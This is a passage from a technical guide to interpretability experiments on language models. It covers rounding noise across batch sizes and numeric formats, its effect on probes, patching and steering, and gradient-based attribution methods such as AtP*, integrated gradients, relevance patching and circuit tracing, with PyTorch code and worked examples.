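*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the varying order to the scheduling of GPU threads. Thinking Machines Lab disagrees and says results vary because the batch varies. It notes that multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times gives the same bits every time, and that a language model's forward pass normally contains no operation whose order depends on timing.

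This seems right for most set-ups, but there are exceptions. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, ran one prompt at a time through Qwen3-8B on an H100 GPU and got two different texts from four identical runs. The variation stopped when they switched off the attention code from Nvidia's cuDNN library. In one case, a logit moved by a single bf16 step, from 24.625 to 24.5, at the 280th generated token, which reversed the order of two competing tokens.

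PyTorch's deterministic mode, `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)`, makes repeated runs give the same results when the arrays have the same shape. It doesn't make a kernel use the same order of operations when the batch size changes. Khatri had this mode on throughout and still measured differences.

Testing at only one batch size and sequence length can be misleading. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared prompts run alone with the same prompts run in a batch, using Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct in bf16. At a length of 384 tokens, a batch of 16 changed the gap between the top two logits at 54% of positions, but a batch of 32 changed it at none. At 512 tokens, none of the batch sizes they tried had any effect. They consider this pattern an accident of the kernels on one type of GPU that nobody should rely on.

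### What happened to the probes

Khatri ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, in fp32, fp16 and bf16. Each model processed a short text and generated 20 tokens, taking the top-scoring token at each step. Khatri stored the residual stream at four depths (after block 3 and at 50%, 75% and 100% of the layers) and at four positions (the last prompt token and generated tokens 5, 10 and 20).

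The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Some were logistic regressions and others were small neural networks. Khatri trained each probe on activations recorded at batch size 4 in one format, then tested it on activations from every other setting. Excluding Gemma in fp16 left 768 probes. Retraining all the probes on the same stored activations gave identical accuracies, so any differences came from running the language models.

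The table shows how far a change in batch size moved the activation at the last prompt token. Each figure is the median length of the difference, divided by the length of the original vector.

| Format | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 0 | 0 | 0.0000005 |
| fp16 | 0.0017 | 0.0013 | failed |
| bf16 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.0049 |

For Gemma, changing the batch size in bf16 moved the activations slightly more than switching from fp32 to bf16 did (0.0049 versus 0.0044). The noise had no consistent direction. Activations at batch size 4 differed from those at 16 no more than from those at 8, as one would expect if each batch size gave an independent set of rounding errors. Deeper layers were only about 1.6 times as noisy as block 3.

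The probes coped well with this. At the last prompt token, 0.076% of verdicts differed between two runs, or about one in 1,300. More of them changed during generation:

| Position | All texts | Same tokens in both runs | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| Generated token 5 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| Generated token 10 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| Generated token 20 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

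As long as the two runs had generated the same tokens, fewer than 0.2% of probe verdicts changed. Most verdicts that changed did so because the probe was applied to different text. When the batch size changed in bf16, 25% of pairs had generated different tokens by token 20, compared with 3.6% in fp16. In fp32, no text changed for any model, and neither did any of the 201,960 probe verdicts.

Accuracy at token 20 changed by only 0.31 percentage points on average, because 6,671 verdicts flipped in one direction and 6,813 in the other. Most of these flips would not have shown up in accuracy alone, so a study of whether a probe is stable should compare its verdicts example by example.

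Changing the batch size in bf16 altered 2.1% of first generated tokens but only 0.14% of probe verdicts at the same position. With a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens, the top two scores are often nearly tied, while a probe on an easy task usually has a wide margin. Probes that monitor for rare misuse work on harder examples and at stricter thresholds, so their verdicts could well be less stable. Batches larger than 16 may also use different kernels, which could change these rates.

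The comparisons between formats are confounded for the two 8B models, which ran on an A100 in fp32 because they did not fit in the memory of the L4 GPU that Khatri used for the other runs. A difference between fp32 and a 16-bit format could therefore come partly from the GPU. The comparisons between batch sizes don't have this problem, and the comparisons made on a single GPU support the same conclusions. The exact zeros for Llama and Qwen at the prompt may be specific to the A100's kernels, since Gemma's fp32 runs on the L4 differed slightly.

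### When the format cannot hold the activations

Gemma-3-4B failed completely in fp16. Some values in its residual stream exceed 65,504, the largest value fp16 can store, and become infinite. Subtracting or dividing these infinities produces NaN ("not a number"), which spreads through the later layers. In every fp16 run, Khatri found NaN in all the logits and in every vector from the middle layer onwards.

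The vectors after block 3 were still finite, so a check on an early layer would have passed. Generation also continued, producing meaningless tokens, because taking the maximum of NaN scores still returns a token number. Checking `torch.isfinite(logits).all()` catches this failure. Running the model in bf16 avoids it, because bf16 has the same range as fp32.

### Longer outputs and other formats

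Reasoning models generate thousands of tokens, and at each one rounding can change which token wins a near-tie. Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The models always chose the top-scoring token. In bf16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a set of competition problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. In fp16 it was 5.74, and in fp32 it was zero.

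That test has only 30 problems, so a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation in bf16 was about 1 point, even though over 90% of the texts diverged. In fp32, 2.2% of those texts still diverged, so fp32 doesn't guarantee identical text when outputs are long and the hardware changes.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how the noise depends on the format. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same texts alone and in a batch of 32, and compared the gap between the top two logits at 32,640 positions:

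| Format | Smallest non-zero change | Standard deviation of the change | Positions where the top token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 0.0625 | 0.084 | 320 |
| fp16 | 0.0078 | 0.0105 | 45 |
| fp32 | 0.000001 | 0.000012 | 0 |

The smallest change scales exactly with the number of fraction bits, which they emphasise, but this is expected because the smallest possible change is the gap between neighbouring numbers. Fp16 has 3 more fraction bits than bf16, so its smallest change is $2^3 = 8$ times smaller. Fp32 has 13 more than fp16, so its smallest change is $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ times smaller. The standard deviations are more informative. They also fall by a factor of 8 from bf16 to fp16, as Khatri found for activations, but only by a factor of about 870 from fp16 to fp32. In fp32, the gaps are so fine that errors accumulated over many additions span dozens of them.

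### Patching and steering

Khatri tested only probes, and the other two studies looked at logits and generated text, so applying their results to interventions is an inference. But the gap between the top two logits is a logit difference, which is the usual measure of a patching effect. If other models have similar noise, a patch that restores 2.0 logits in bf16 is far above it, while a head's effect of 0.05 on one prompt is too small to distinguish from it. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce a standard deviation of 0.084 to about 0.008 if the errors are independent.

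The baseline and the patched run should have the same batch shape. If an experimenter runs the baseline prompt alone but tests the 144 heads of GPT-2 small in batches of 32, with a different head patched in each row, the baseline's rounding error appears in every measured effect. Including an unpatched copy of the prompt in each batch avoids this, as long as the kernels treat all rows alike. *CoRun* (2026) calls such kernels position-invariant, and Thinking Machines Lab notes that most matrix multiplication libraries have this property. The last batch of a sweep is often smaller, so it needs to be padded with dummy rows.

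With matching shapes, replacing an activation with itself should usually change nothing at all. That is a strict test of the code but a poor estimate of the noise. Once a real patch changes some values, the later layers round different numbers, and the errors in the two runs no longer cancel. Running the unpatched prompt at several batch sizes gives a more realistic noise floor:

```python
def logit_diff(n):
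    with torch.no_grad():
        logits = model(ids.repeat(n, 1)).logits[0, -1].float()
    return (logits[mary] - logits[john]).item()

values = [logit_diff(n) for n in (1, 3, 8, 20, 32)]
print(max(values) - min(values))
```

If all five values are identical, the kernels may just happen to produce the same result at these shapes, so other batch sizes and prompt lengths are worth trying. Measuring an effect no larger than the printed range requires fp32 or an average over many prompts.

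Rounding most affects measures built from small differences between activations. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged models, measured how much activation difference each layer generates. Recomputing this in fp32 showed that 75% to 90% of the bf16 measurement was rounding. The bf16 results were similar for every task only because rounding doesn't depend on the task, but that similarity had made them look plausible. Comparisons between two conditions still held because both contained the same amount of rounding.

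A small error can also spoil a matched control. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), one test compared a steering vector with another direction built to have the same first-order effect on the output. Converting to bf16 pushed the mismatch about 0.0001 past the preset tolerance. The study rightly reports the test as inconclusive instead of relaxing the tolerance afterwards.

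Means and other metrics should be computed in fp32 even if the model runs in bf16. If code adds up activations in a bf16 tensor and a coordinate is 1 on every token, the total stops at 256, because the next bf16 value is 258 and 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. After 1,000 tokens, the mean comes out as 0.256 instead of 1. Calling `.float()` on each activation before adding it prevents this.

For generated text, the experimenter should separate changes in the activations from changes in the words. If steering changes 30% of the outputs within 20 tokens, most of that could be noise, because a different batch size changed 25% in Khatri's bf16 runs without any steering. A control needs two unsteered runs at different batch sizes. To measure how steering affects the activations at a later token, the experimenter can run the same saved text through the model with and without the vector. Khatri likewise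 suggests processing the finished text again before applying a probe.

### Separating a bug from rounding

The noise floor for comparing a model in TransformerLens with Hugging Face's version depends on the format and the attention code:

| Format and attention code | Largest difference to expect |
|---|---|
| fp32, eager | 0.00005 |
| fp32, PyTorch's fused attention (`sdpa`) | 0.0005 |
| bf16, eager | 0.01 |

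The bf16 limit of 0.01 is too low for large logits. Above 2, neighbouring bf16 numbers are more than 0.01 apart, so logits from two correct runs either match exactly or differ by more than the limit. A limit based on rounding noise measured on the model being tested is safer.

Rerunning both models in fp64, the 64-bit format, can show whether a difference close to the floor comes from rounding or from a bug, which is impossible to tell from its size alone. Fp64 has 29 more fraction bits than fp32, so rounding errors shrink by a factor of $2^{29}$, or about 500 million. A difference of 0.0003 will fall to around 0.000000000001 if it comes from rounding and stay near 0.0003 if it comes from a bug. A rounding difference may fall by less if part of the model converts its values to fp32 internally.

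Fp64 takes twice the memory of fp32 and is slow on many GPUs, but the test usually needs only a prompt of a few tokens. It also works for an intervention that should have no effect.

### Why expert routing magnifies small errors

In a mixture-of-experts model, rounding can change which $k$ experts process a token. How easily this happens depends on the margin between the last expert chosen and the first one left out, which *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) defines as

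$$\gamma_k = g_{(k)} - g_{(k+1)}$$

where $g_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest score. Suppose the scores are 2.310, 1.874, 1.871 and 0.900, and the model uses two experts. The margin is 0.003, but bf16 numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart. A rounding error can easily swap the second and third experts, and the token then goes through a different MLP. With a margin of 0.5, the same error would have no effect on the choice.

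A patching experiment should therefore record which experts each run used. If a tiny patch has a large effect at a few tokens, and the experts changed at those tokens, repeating the run in fp32 shows whether the change was real or caused by rounding. TransformerLens recommends using a more precise format and unprocessed weights to reduce such errors.

Khatri didn't test any mixture-of-experts models, but *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on how much their text varies. The study ran each model on 1,319 mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and on 484 for Llama-3.1-70B, a dense model. The final answers changed on only 33 and 16 problems, respectively. This fits the idea that routing magnifies errors, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

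### The cost of repeatable results

An experimenter who controls the batches can often get repeatable results with little slowdown. Qi and colleagues keep the number of rows fixed and pad each prompt to one of a few fixed widths. In their tests, a prompt's tokens and top 20 logits stayed identical to the last bit when the other prompts in the batch changed. Their method took 0.5% to 0.8% longer than ordinary batching in PyTorch.

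The batch size in a serving engine keeps changing, so reproducible output requires batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 completions of one prompt with Qwen3-235B, always choosing the top-scoring token, and got 80 different texts. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 were identical. In a separate speed test with Qwen3-8B, these kernels took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26.

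vLLM now has such a mode. According to vLLM's *batch invariance*, a page of its documentation, setting `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1` turns it on, and Nvidia GPUs need compute capability 8.0 or higher. It can be expensive. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, another engine, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per output token as the default settings. Their own system, Detent, keeps the fast kernels but fixes how the engine chooses between them, and took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. One request can also slow down all the others. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), throughput fell by 56% when one of 11 requests needed deterministic output, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.

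Batch-invariant kernels make bf16 results repeatable but no more precise. Large logits still move in steps of 0.125, and a patched run still rounds differently from its baseline. Measuring small effects requires fp32, which Yuan and colleagues report takes about twice the memory and time of bf16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in bf16 and converts each one to fp32 just before use. It uses 34% less memory than full fp32, and fewer than 3.4% of outputs diverged between set-ups. TF32 should be off with either method, because this GPU setting multiplies fp32 numbers at roughly the precision of fp16.

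Fp32 with a fixed batch shape is a sensible default for patching on models of a few billion parameters, where doubling the run time rarely matters. Larger models may have to run in bf16, with metrics computed in fp32 and a measured noise floor. The batch-invariant mode is most useful for experiments on generated text.

Some set-ups for models in 8-bit formats scale all the activations in a batch by a single number that depends on the largest of them, so one user's prompt can change the scale for everyone else's in the batch. Xin and colleagues point out that avoiding this requires a fixed scale or a separate one for each token.

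## Attribution patching and gradients through model internals

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each site, where a site is one component at one token position. The 14-token sentence about Mary and John has 516,096 sites in GPT-2 small if every unit inside an MLP counts as a component. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports 2.7 billion sites for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate every site's effect at once. The estimates can be badly wrong, and the code that computes them can fail without raising an error.

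### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Let $a$ be the activation at one site in the destination run, $a'$ the activation at the same site in the source run, and $M$ the metric, such as the logit difference. The gradient $\nabla M(a)$ gives the rate at which the metric changes with each coordinate of $a$. For a small change,

$$M(a') \approx M(a) + (a' - a)\cdot\nabla M(a)$$

so the estimated effect of the patch is

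$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a)\cdot\nabla M(a)$$

With a source activation of (1.5, 0.2), a destination activation of (0.5, 0.6) and a gradient of (2, 1), the estimate is 1.0 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

One backward pass computes the gradient at every site, so the cost doesn't depend on the number of sites:

| Sites in GPT-2 small, 14 tokens | Exact patching | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|
| 12 MLP outputs | 168 forward passes | 2 forward, 1 backward |
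| 144 attention heads | 2,016 forward passes | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| 36,864 MLP units | 516,096 forward passes | 2 forward, 1 backward |

This code estimates the effect of patching each MLP output at each position:

```python
model.eval()
model.requires_grad_(False)

def run(ids):
    acts = []
    handles = [block.mlp.register_forward_hook(
                   lambda module, inputs, output: acts.append(output))
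               for block in model.transformer.h]
    emb = model.get_input_embeddings()(ids).requires_grad_(True)
    logits = model(inputs_embeds=emb).logits[0, -1]
    for handle in handles:
        handle.remove()
    return acts, logits[mary] - logits[john]

with torch.no_grad():
    source, _ = run(source_ids)
dest, metric = run(destination_ids)
grads = torch.autograd.grad(metric, dest)
effects = [((s - d.detach()) * g).sum(-1)
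           for s, d, g in zip(source, dest, grads)]
```

`effects[5][0, 9]` is the estimate for the sixth layer's MLP at the second "John". The gradient has to come from the destination run, because the source run's gradient is for estimating the reverse patch, in which the destination's activation replaces the source's.

### When the straight line is wrong

The estimate assumes that the metric keeps changing at its initial rate throughout the patch. Suppose the metric is the output of a ReLU, and a patch moves the input from −1 to 2. The output rises from 0 to 2, so the true effect is 2. But the gradient at −1 is 0, so the estimate is also 0. If the patch instead moves the input from 2 to −1, the true effect is −2 and the estimate is −3.

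The experimenter can avoid this error by patching the ReLU's output instead of its input. The output moves from 0 to 2 with a gradient of 1, so the estimate is exactly 2. Kramár and colleagues therefore measure MLP units after the activation function. Exact patching gives the same result at either site.

Attention has a similar problem. Suppose a head has two keys with scores of 8 and 0, so the second key gets a weight of only 0.0003. A patch that raises the second score to 16 raises this weight to 0.9997, but the gradient gives an estimated rise of only about 0.005 because the softmax is almost flat at the original scores.

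Errors can also arise when a component's effects nearly cancel. If a component adds 5 to the metric directly and subtracts 4 through a later layer, its true effect is 1. If the gradient estimate of the second effect is 25% too large, the total comes out as 5 − 5 = 0, and the component appears to do nothing.

Kramár and colleagues addressed the last two problems in a method they named AtP\*. For patches to queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only from there on:

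$$\hat\Delta = \sum_i (w'_i - w_i)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial w_i}$$

where $w_i$ and $w'_i$ are the weights before and after the patch. This takes less computation than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys together. To deal with cancellation, AtP\* runs one more backward pass per layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In the example above, the pass that blocks the later layer gives an estimate of 5, so the average can't be zero.

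They tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest true effects and confirm them by exact patching. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative based on patching components in random order or in groups, and AtP\* did better still. An overestimate wastes only one exact patch, but a component whose effect is wrongly estimated as near zero may never be patched exactly. They evaluated only how well the methods ranked components, not the accuracy of the estimated effect sizes.

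Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP\* for a single pair of prompts. When averaging over many prompts, they recommend only the attention repair for queries and keys, and plain attribution patching for MLP units, because effects that cancel exactly on one prompt rarely do so on the others.

### Averaging the gradient along the path

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at the starting point with an average over $S$ points between the two activations:

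$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a)\cdot\frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S}\nabla M\!\left(a + \frac{k - \frac12}{S}(a' - a)\right)$$

In the ReLU example, the midpoints of four steps are −0.625, 0.125, 0.875 and 1.625. The gradients there are 0, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.75, so the estimate is 3 × 0.75 = 2.25. With 100 steps, the estimate is 2.01.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared this method with a correction based on second derivatives. With $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, the correction adds $\frac12\delta^\top H\delta$ to the estimate. It can also split the patch into several steps and correct each one. The table gives the mean error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

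| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

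The one-step correction made the estimates for Pythia much worse because the patches were too large for a second-order approximation. The correction wouldn't help in the ReLU example either, since the second derivative at −1 is also 0.

With enough steps, integration should reduce the error to zero, because the average gradient then gives the exact effect. But on Pythia-410M the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and about 18.5% with 35. Rounding is unlikely to explain so much, so the gradients and the exact patches may correspond to slightly different interventions. The table is therefore better evidence for the ranking of the methods than for the size of their errors.

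Compute is a bigger problem. Zhang and Wang did not run integrated gradients on models of 8 billion parameters or more because it would take about 25 GPU-days per task. They integrated separately for each head. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps take 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Exact patching takes only 1,024 forward passes, so there is no reason to integrate one head at a time. Moving all the activations in a layer along the path together takes only $S$ passes per layer for $S$ steps, but each estimate then includes interactions with the other activations.

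Correcting individual heads with second derivatives has the same problem, because each head needs its own backward pass through the gradient computation. If only a few heads look suspicious, patching them exactly is simpler.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, also use exact patches to improve the estimates for components they haven't patched. On a single prompt, they patch a small sample of components, some with large estimates and some with small ones, and compute each estimate's error. They add the median error to every unchecked estimate, then use the remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.40, the median adds 0.03, while the mean would add 0.104 because of the one outlier.

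With 256 exact patches per layer on Gemma-2-9B, the correction gave a mean error 17% to 26% lower than spending the same time only on the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. Taking the median error from the components with the largest estimates instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the correction matters mainly for measuring the smaller ones.

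Zhang and colleagues also used errors measured on earlier prompts to correct averages over many prompts. This cut the error by 75% to 79% on factual recall but raised it by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on the indirect object task. They had measured errors only for components with large estimates on the earlier prompts, which probably biased the correction.

### Changing the backward pass

Relevance patching keeps the formula and the cost of attribution patching but replaces the gradient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as using a replacement model with the same forward pass and a modified backward pass. In PyTorch, calling `.detach()` on part of a calculation makes the backward pass treat that part as a constant. For layer normalisation, the constant is the divisor:

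```python
def normalise(x, eps=1e-5):
    x = x - x.mean(-1, keepdim=True)
    scale = (x.pow(2).mean(-1, keepdim=True) + eps).sqrt()
    return x / scale.detach()
```

GPT-2's activation function, GELU, multiplies $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. Relevance patching treats $\Phi(x)$ as a constant when computing the gradient. For example, when $x$ moves from −1 to 2, GELU rises by 2.11. The ordinary gradient at −1 gives an estimate of −0.25, which has the wrong sign. The modified gradient gives 0.48, which has the right sign but is still much too small.

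Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared both methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts from the indirect object task. Each cell gives the correlation with exact patching, first for attribution patching and then for relevance patching:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention output | MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
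| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

The gain on GPT-2's MLPs is very large and requires no extra run time. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the study, relevance patching is better than attribution patching but not good enough to replace exact patching. A high correlation also doesn't show that the estimates are the right size, since estimates that are all half the true values correlate perfectly with them.

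For circuits made of SAE latents in Pythia-70M, Jafari and colleagues found that relevance patching did about as well as integrated gradients with ten steps. Relevance patching looks like the best first pass for MLP outputs and the residual stream, followed by exact patching of the top candidates. Its rules depend on the architecture, so each new type of model needs its own. A simple test of an implementation is to compare the logits with and without the `.detach()` calls. They should match to within rounding, because `.detach()` changes only the backward pass.

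### Stop-gradients in circuit tracing

Circuit tracing uses the same trick to make gradients exact for a simplified version of the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. An error term makes up the difference between the CLT's output and the real MLP output, so the activations on the prompt under study exactly match the original model's.

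They then hold the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at their values for that prompt. Everything between one latent's output and another latent's input is now addition and multiplication by constants. The direct effect of source latent $s$ on target latent $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_{s,\ell}^\top \, J_{\ell \to t} \, e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_{s,\ell}$ is the vector it adds to the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the encoder vector that the target applies to the stream. $J_{\ell \to t}$ contains the derivatives of the stream at the target's position with respect to the stream at the source's position, computed with stop-gradients on the attention weights, the normalization denominators and the MLP outputs.

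Suppose a latent at "John" has an activation of 3, and a head carries its output to the final "to". After passing through the head's value and output matrices, the latent's decoder vector has a dot product of 0.8 with the target's encoder vector. If the attention weight is 0.5 and the normalisations together divide by 2, the direct effect is 3 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.6. Setting the source latent's activation to zero in the simplified model lowers the target's input by exactly 0.6.

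*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) provides an open-source implementation for models of up to 14 billion parameters. One backward pass from a target gives the direct effect of every earlier latent, embedding and error term on that target. By default, the library starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those cover 95% of the probability. It leaves the transcoders' decoder weights on disk until it needs them, because a set of transcoders is often much larger than the model. Longer prompts have more active latents, so they need more backward passes and a larger table of effects.

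Because of this linearity, researchers can test the code by checking that a latent's input before its activation function equals the sum of all the direct effects on it, plus any constant biases. A missing stop-gradient on a divisor or an attention weight will usually break this equality.

The simplified model doesn't explain why a head attended to "John". In the full model, switching off the source latent could also change the attention weight, and the target's input might then fall by 2 instead of 0.6. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. They suspect the word acts mainly by changing where heads attend.

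*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds them to attribution graphs. This isn't yet standard in open tools. For example, *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) computes its graphs with circuit-tracer and lists frozen attention patterns as a limitation.

The graph also doesn't trace what caused the error terms, and the latents may work differently from the MLPs they replace, even though the outputs match on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore check their graphs by changing latents in the real model, and find that the results mostly but not always agree with the graphs.

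A direct effect can also mislead about what a latent does. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a latent in GPT-2 small that activated most strongly on the larger years in lists of dates. On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", its direct effect favoured numbers above 60, largely regardless of the starting year. Goodfire doesn't know why but suggests that the direct effect leaves out interactions with other latents.

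### Getting gradients out of PyTorch

Attribution patching doesn't use weight gradients, so the code turns them off. This saves 16 GB of memory for a model with 8 billion parameters in bf16. But PyTorch records operations for a backward pass only if some input requires a gradient. With frozen weights and token IDs as input, none does, and the backward pass raises an error. The code therefore turns gradients on for the embeddings.

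PyTorch doesn't fill in the `.grad` attribute of intermediate tensors unless the code calls `retain_grad()` on them before the backward pass. Passing the tensors to `torch.autograd.grad`, as above, makes this call unnecessary. In both cases the hook must save the tensor that the model goes on to use. The `record` hook in the first section saved a detached copy, so asking for its gradient raises an error. A copy made with `clone` alone still requires a gradient, but the metric doesn't depend on the copy. PyTorch raises an error for this too, or returns `None` if the code passes `allow_unused=True`. Code that converts `None` to zero would then report that the site has no effect.

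Hugging Face's `generate` function turns gradients off, so activations recorded during generation can't be used for attribution. The solution is to generate the text first and then run it through one ordinary forward pass with gradients on.

In-place operations such as `output += v` overwrite a tensor's memory. PyTorch raises an error if the backward pass needs the old values, but it often doesn't need them, because the gradient of addition doesn't depend on them. If a hook saved the tensor earlier without cloning it, the saved copy then holds the steered activation, and every difference between source and destination is off by $v$. Writing `output = output + v` and returning the result avoids this.

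Gradient checkpointing saves memory by discarding activations in the forward pass and recomputing them in the backward pass. Hooks inside the recomputed part run twice, which can cause several errors:

- A list of activations gets extra entries, in a different order.
- The steering hook that counts tokens would start its second run where the first stopped, and so steer the wrong positions or none.
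- If the code removes an intervention hook before the backward pass, PyTorch recomputes the activations without the intervention.

PyTorch can detect when a recomputed tensor has a different shape, but by default it doesn't compare the values. Hooks should therefore stay in place until the backward pass ends, save activations by name instead of appending them, and make the same change each time they run. Hugging Face's models use checkpointing only in training mode, which turns on dropout in models that have it. Dropout randomly sets some activations to zero, so the experimenter has to turn it off separately.

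Memory limits the length of the prompt. With eager attention, Llama-3.1-8B computes 32 × 32 × 2,048² attention weights for a prompt of 2,048 tokens. These take up 8.6 GB in bf16, and the backward pass needs all of them. Fused attention recomputes the weights instead of storing them, but then the experimenter can't freeze them individually. When memory use grows with every prompt, the cause is often a list of metrics still attached to their computation graphs, which keeps those graphs in memory. Storing `metric.item()` instead fixes this.

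For a batch, the code should sum the prompts' metrics before the backward pass. The prompts don't affect each other, so each activation gets the gradient of its own prompt's metric. Taking the mean would divide every estimate by the batch size, so estimates from a smaller final batch would be larger than those from the other batches.

### Gradients that change with the batch

In practice, batching can change an example's gradient even if the code is correct. Bergson, a library that computes gradients for individual documents, includes a test for this. Bergson's *Numerical Stability* attributes the problem to the fast attention implementations in PyTorch and notes that only some models have it. This command runs the test:

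```
bergson test_model_configuration --model <model_name>
```

It compares gradients in padded batches and in batches of equal-length texts, which helps separate a padding problem from a numerical one. It then tries increasingly strict settings until the gradients agree, and reports which options the model needs. It also detects duplicated special tokens in chat templates.

The mildest option, `--force_math_sdp`, switches to PyTorch's plain attention code. If this isn't enough, the next step is fp32 with TF32 multiplication, followed by full fp32. Bergson's developers timed the settings on 500 documents using an A100 GPU:

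| Setting | Pythia-160M | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 31.2 s | 45.5 s |
| bf16, plain attention | 31.0 s | 53.9 s |
| fp32 with TF32, plain attention | 27.5 s | 54.0 s |
| Full fp32, plain attention | 40.6 s | 141.2 s |

Full fp32 took about three times as long as bf16 on the larger model, so it makes sense to run the test before switching to fp32. Bergson is built for studying training data, but attribution patching depends on the same backward pass. An experimenter can compare a prompt's estimated effects when it runs alone with those when it runs in a batch, just as with activations.

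### Checking a gradient with finite differences

A finite-difference check changes an activation slightly in both directions and measures the effect on the metric. For a direction $u$ and a small step $\varepsilon$,

$$\nabla M(a)\cdot u \approx \frac{M(a + \varepsilon u) - M(a - \varepsilon u)}{2\varepsilon}$$

The right-hand side needs only forward passes, so it doesn't share any mistakes in the backward pass.

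```python
model.double()
mlp = model.transformer.h[5].mlp

def metric(shift):
    handle = mlp.register_forward_hook(
        lambda module, inputs, output: output + shift)
    logits = model(destination_ids).logits[0, -1]
    handle.remove()
    return logits[mary] - logits[john]

shift = torch.zeros(1, 14, 768, dtype=torch.float64,
                    device=model.device, requires_grad=True)
grad, = torch.autograd.grad(metric(shift), shift)

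u, eps = torch.randn_like(shift), 1e-5
with torch.no_grad():
    numeric = (metric(eps * u) - metric(-eps * u)) / (2 * eps)
print(((grad * u).sum() - numeric).abs() / numeric.abs())
```

The check should run in fp64. If the slope is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, the two metrics differ by only 0.0001, so an fp32 rounding error of 0.00005 could change the result by half. A larger step reduces the effect of rounding but increases the error from the metric's curvature.

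Relevance patching and circuit tracing change the gradient on purpose, so they should fail this check on the ordinary model. The check is valid for them only if the forward passes hold constant the same quantities as the backward pass.

An attribution estimate can pass the check and still be inaccurate. In the ReLU example, a small step around −1 also gives a slope of 0. The experimenter still needs to compare some estimates with exact patches.

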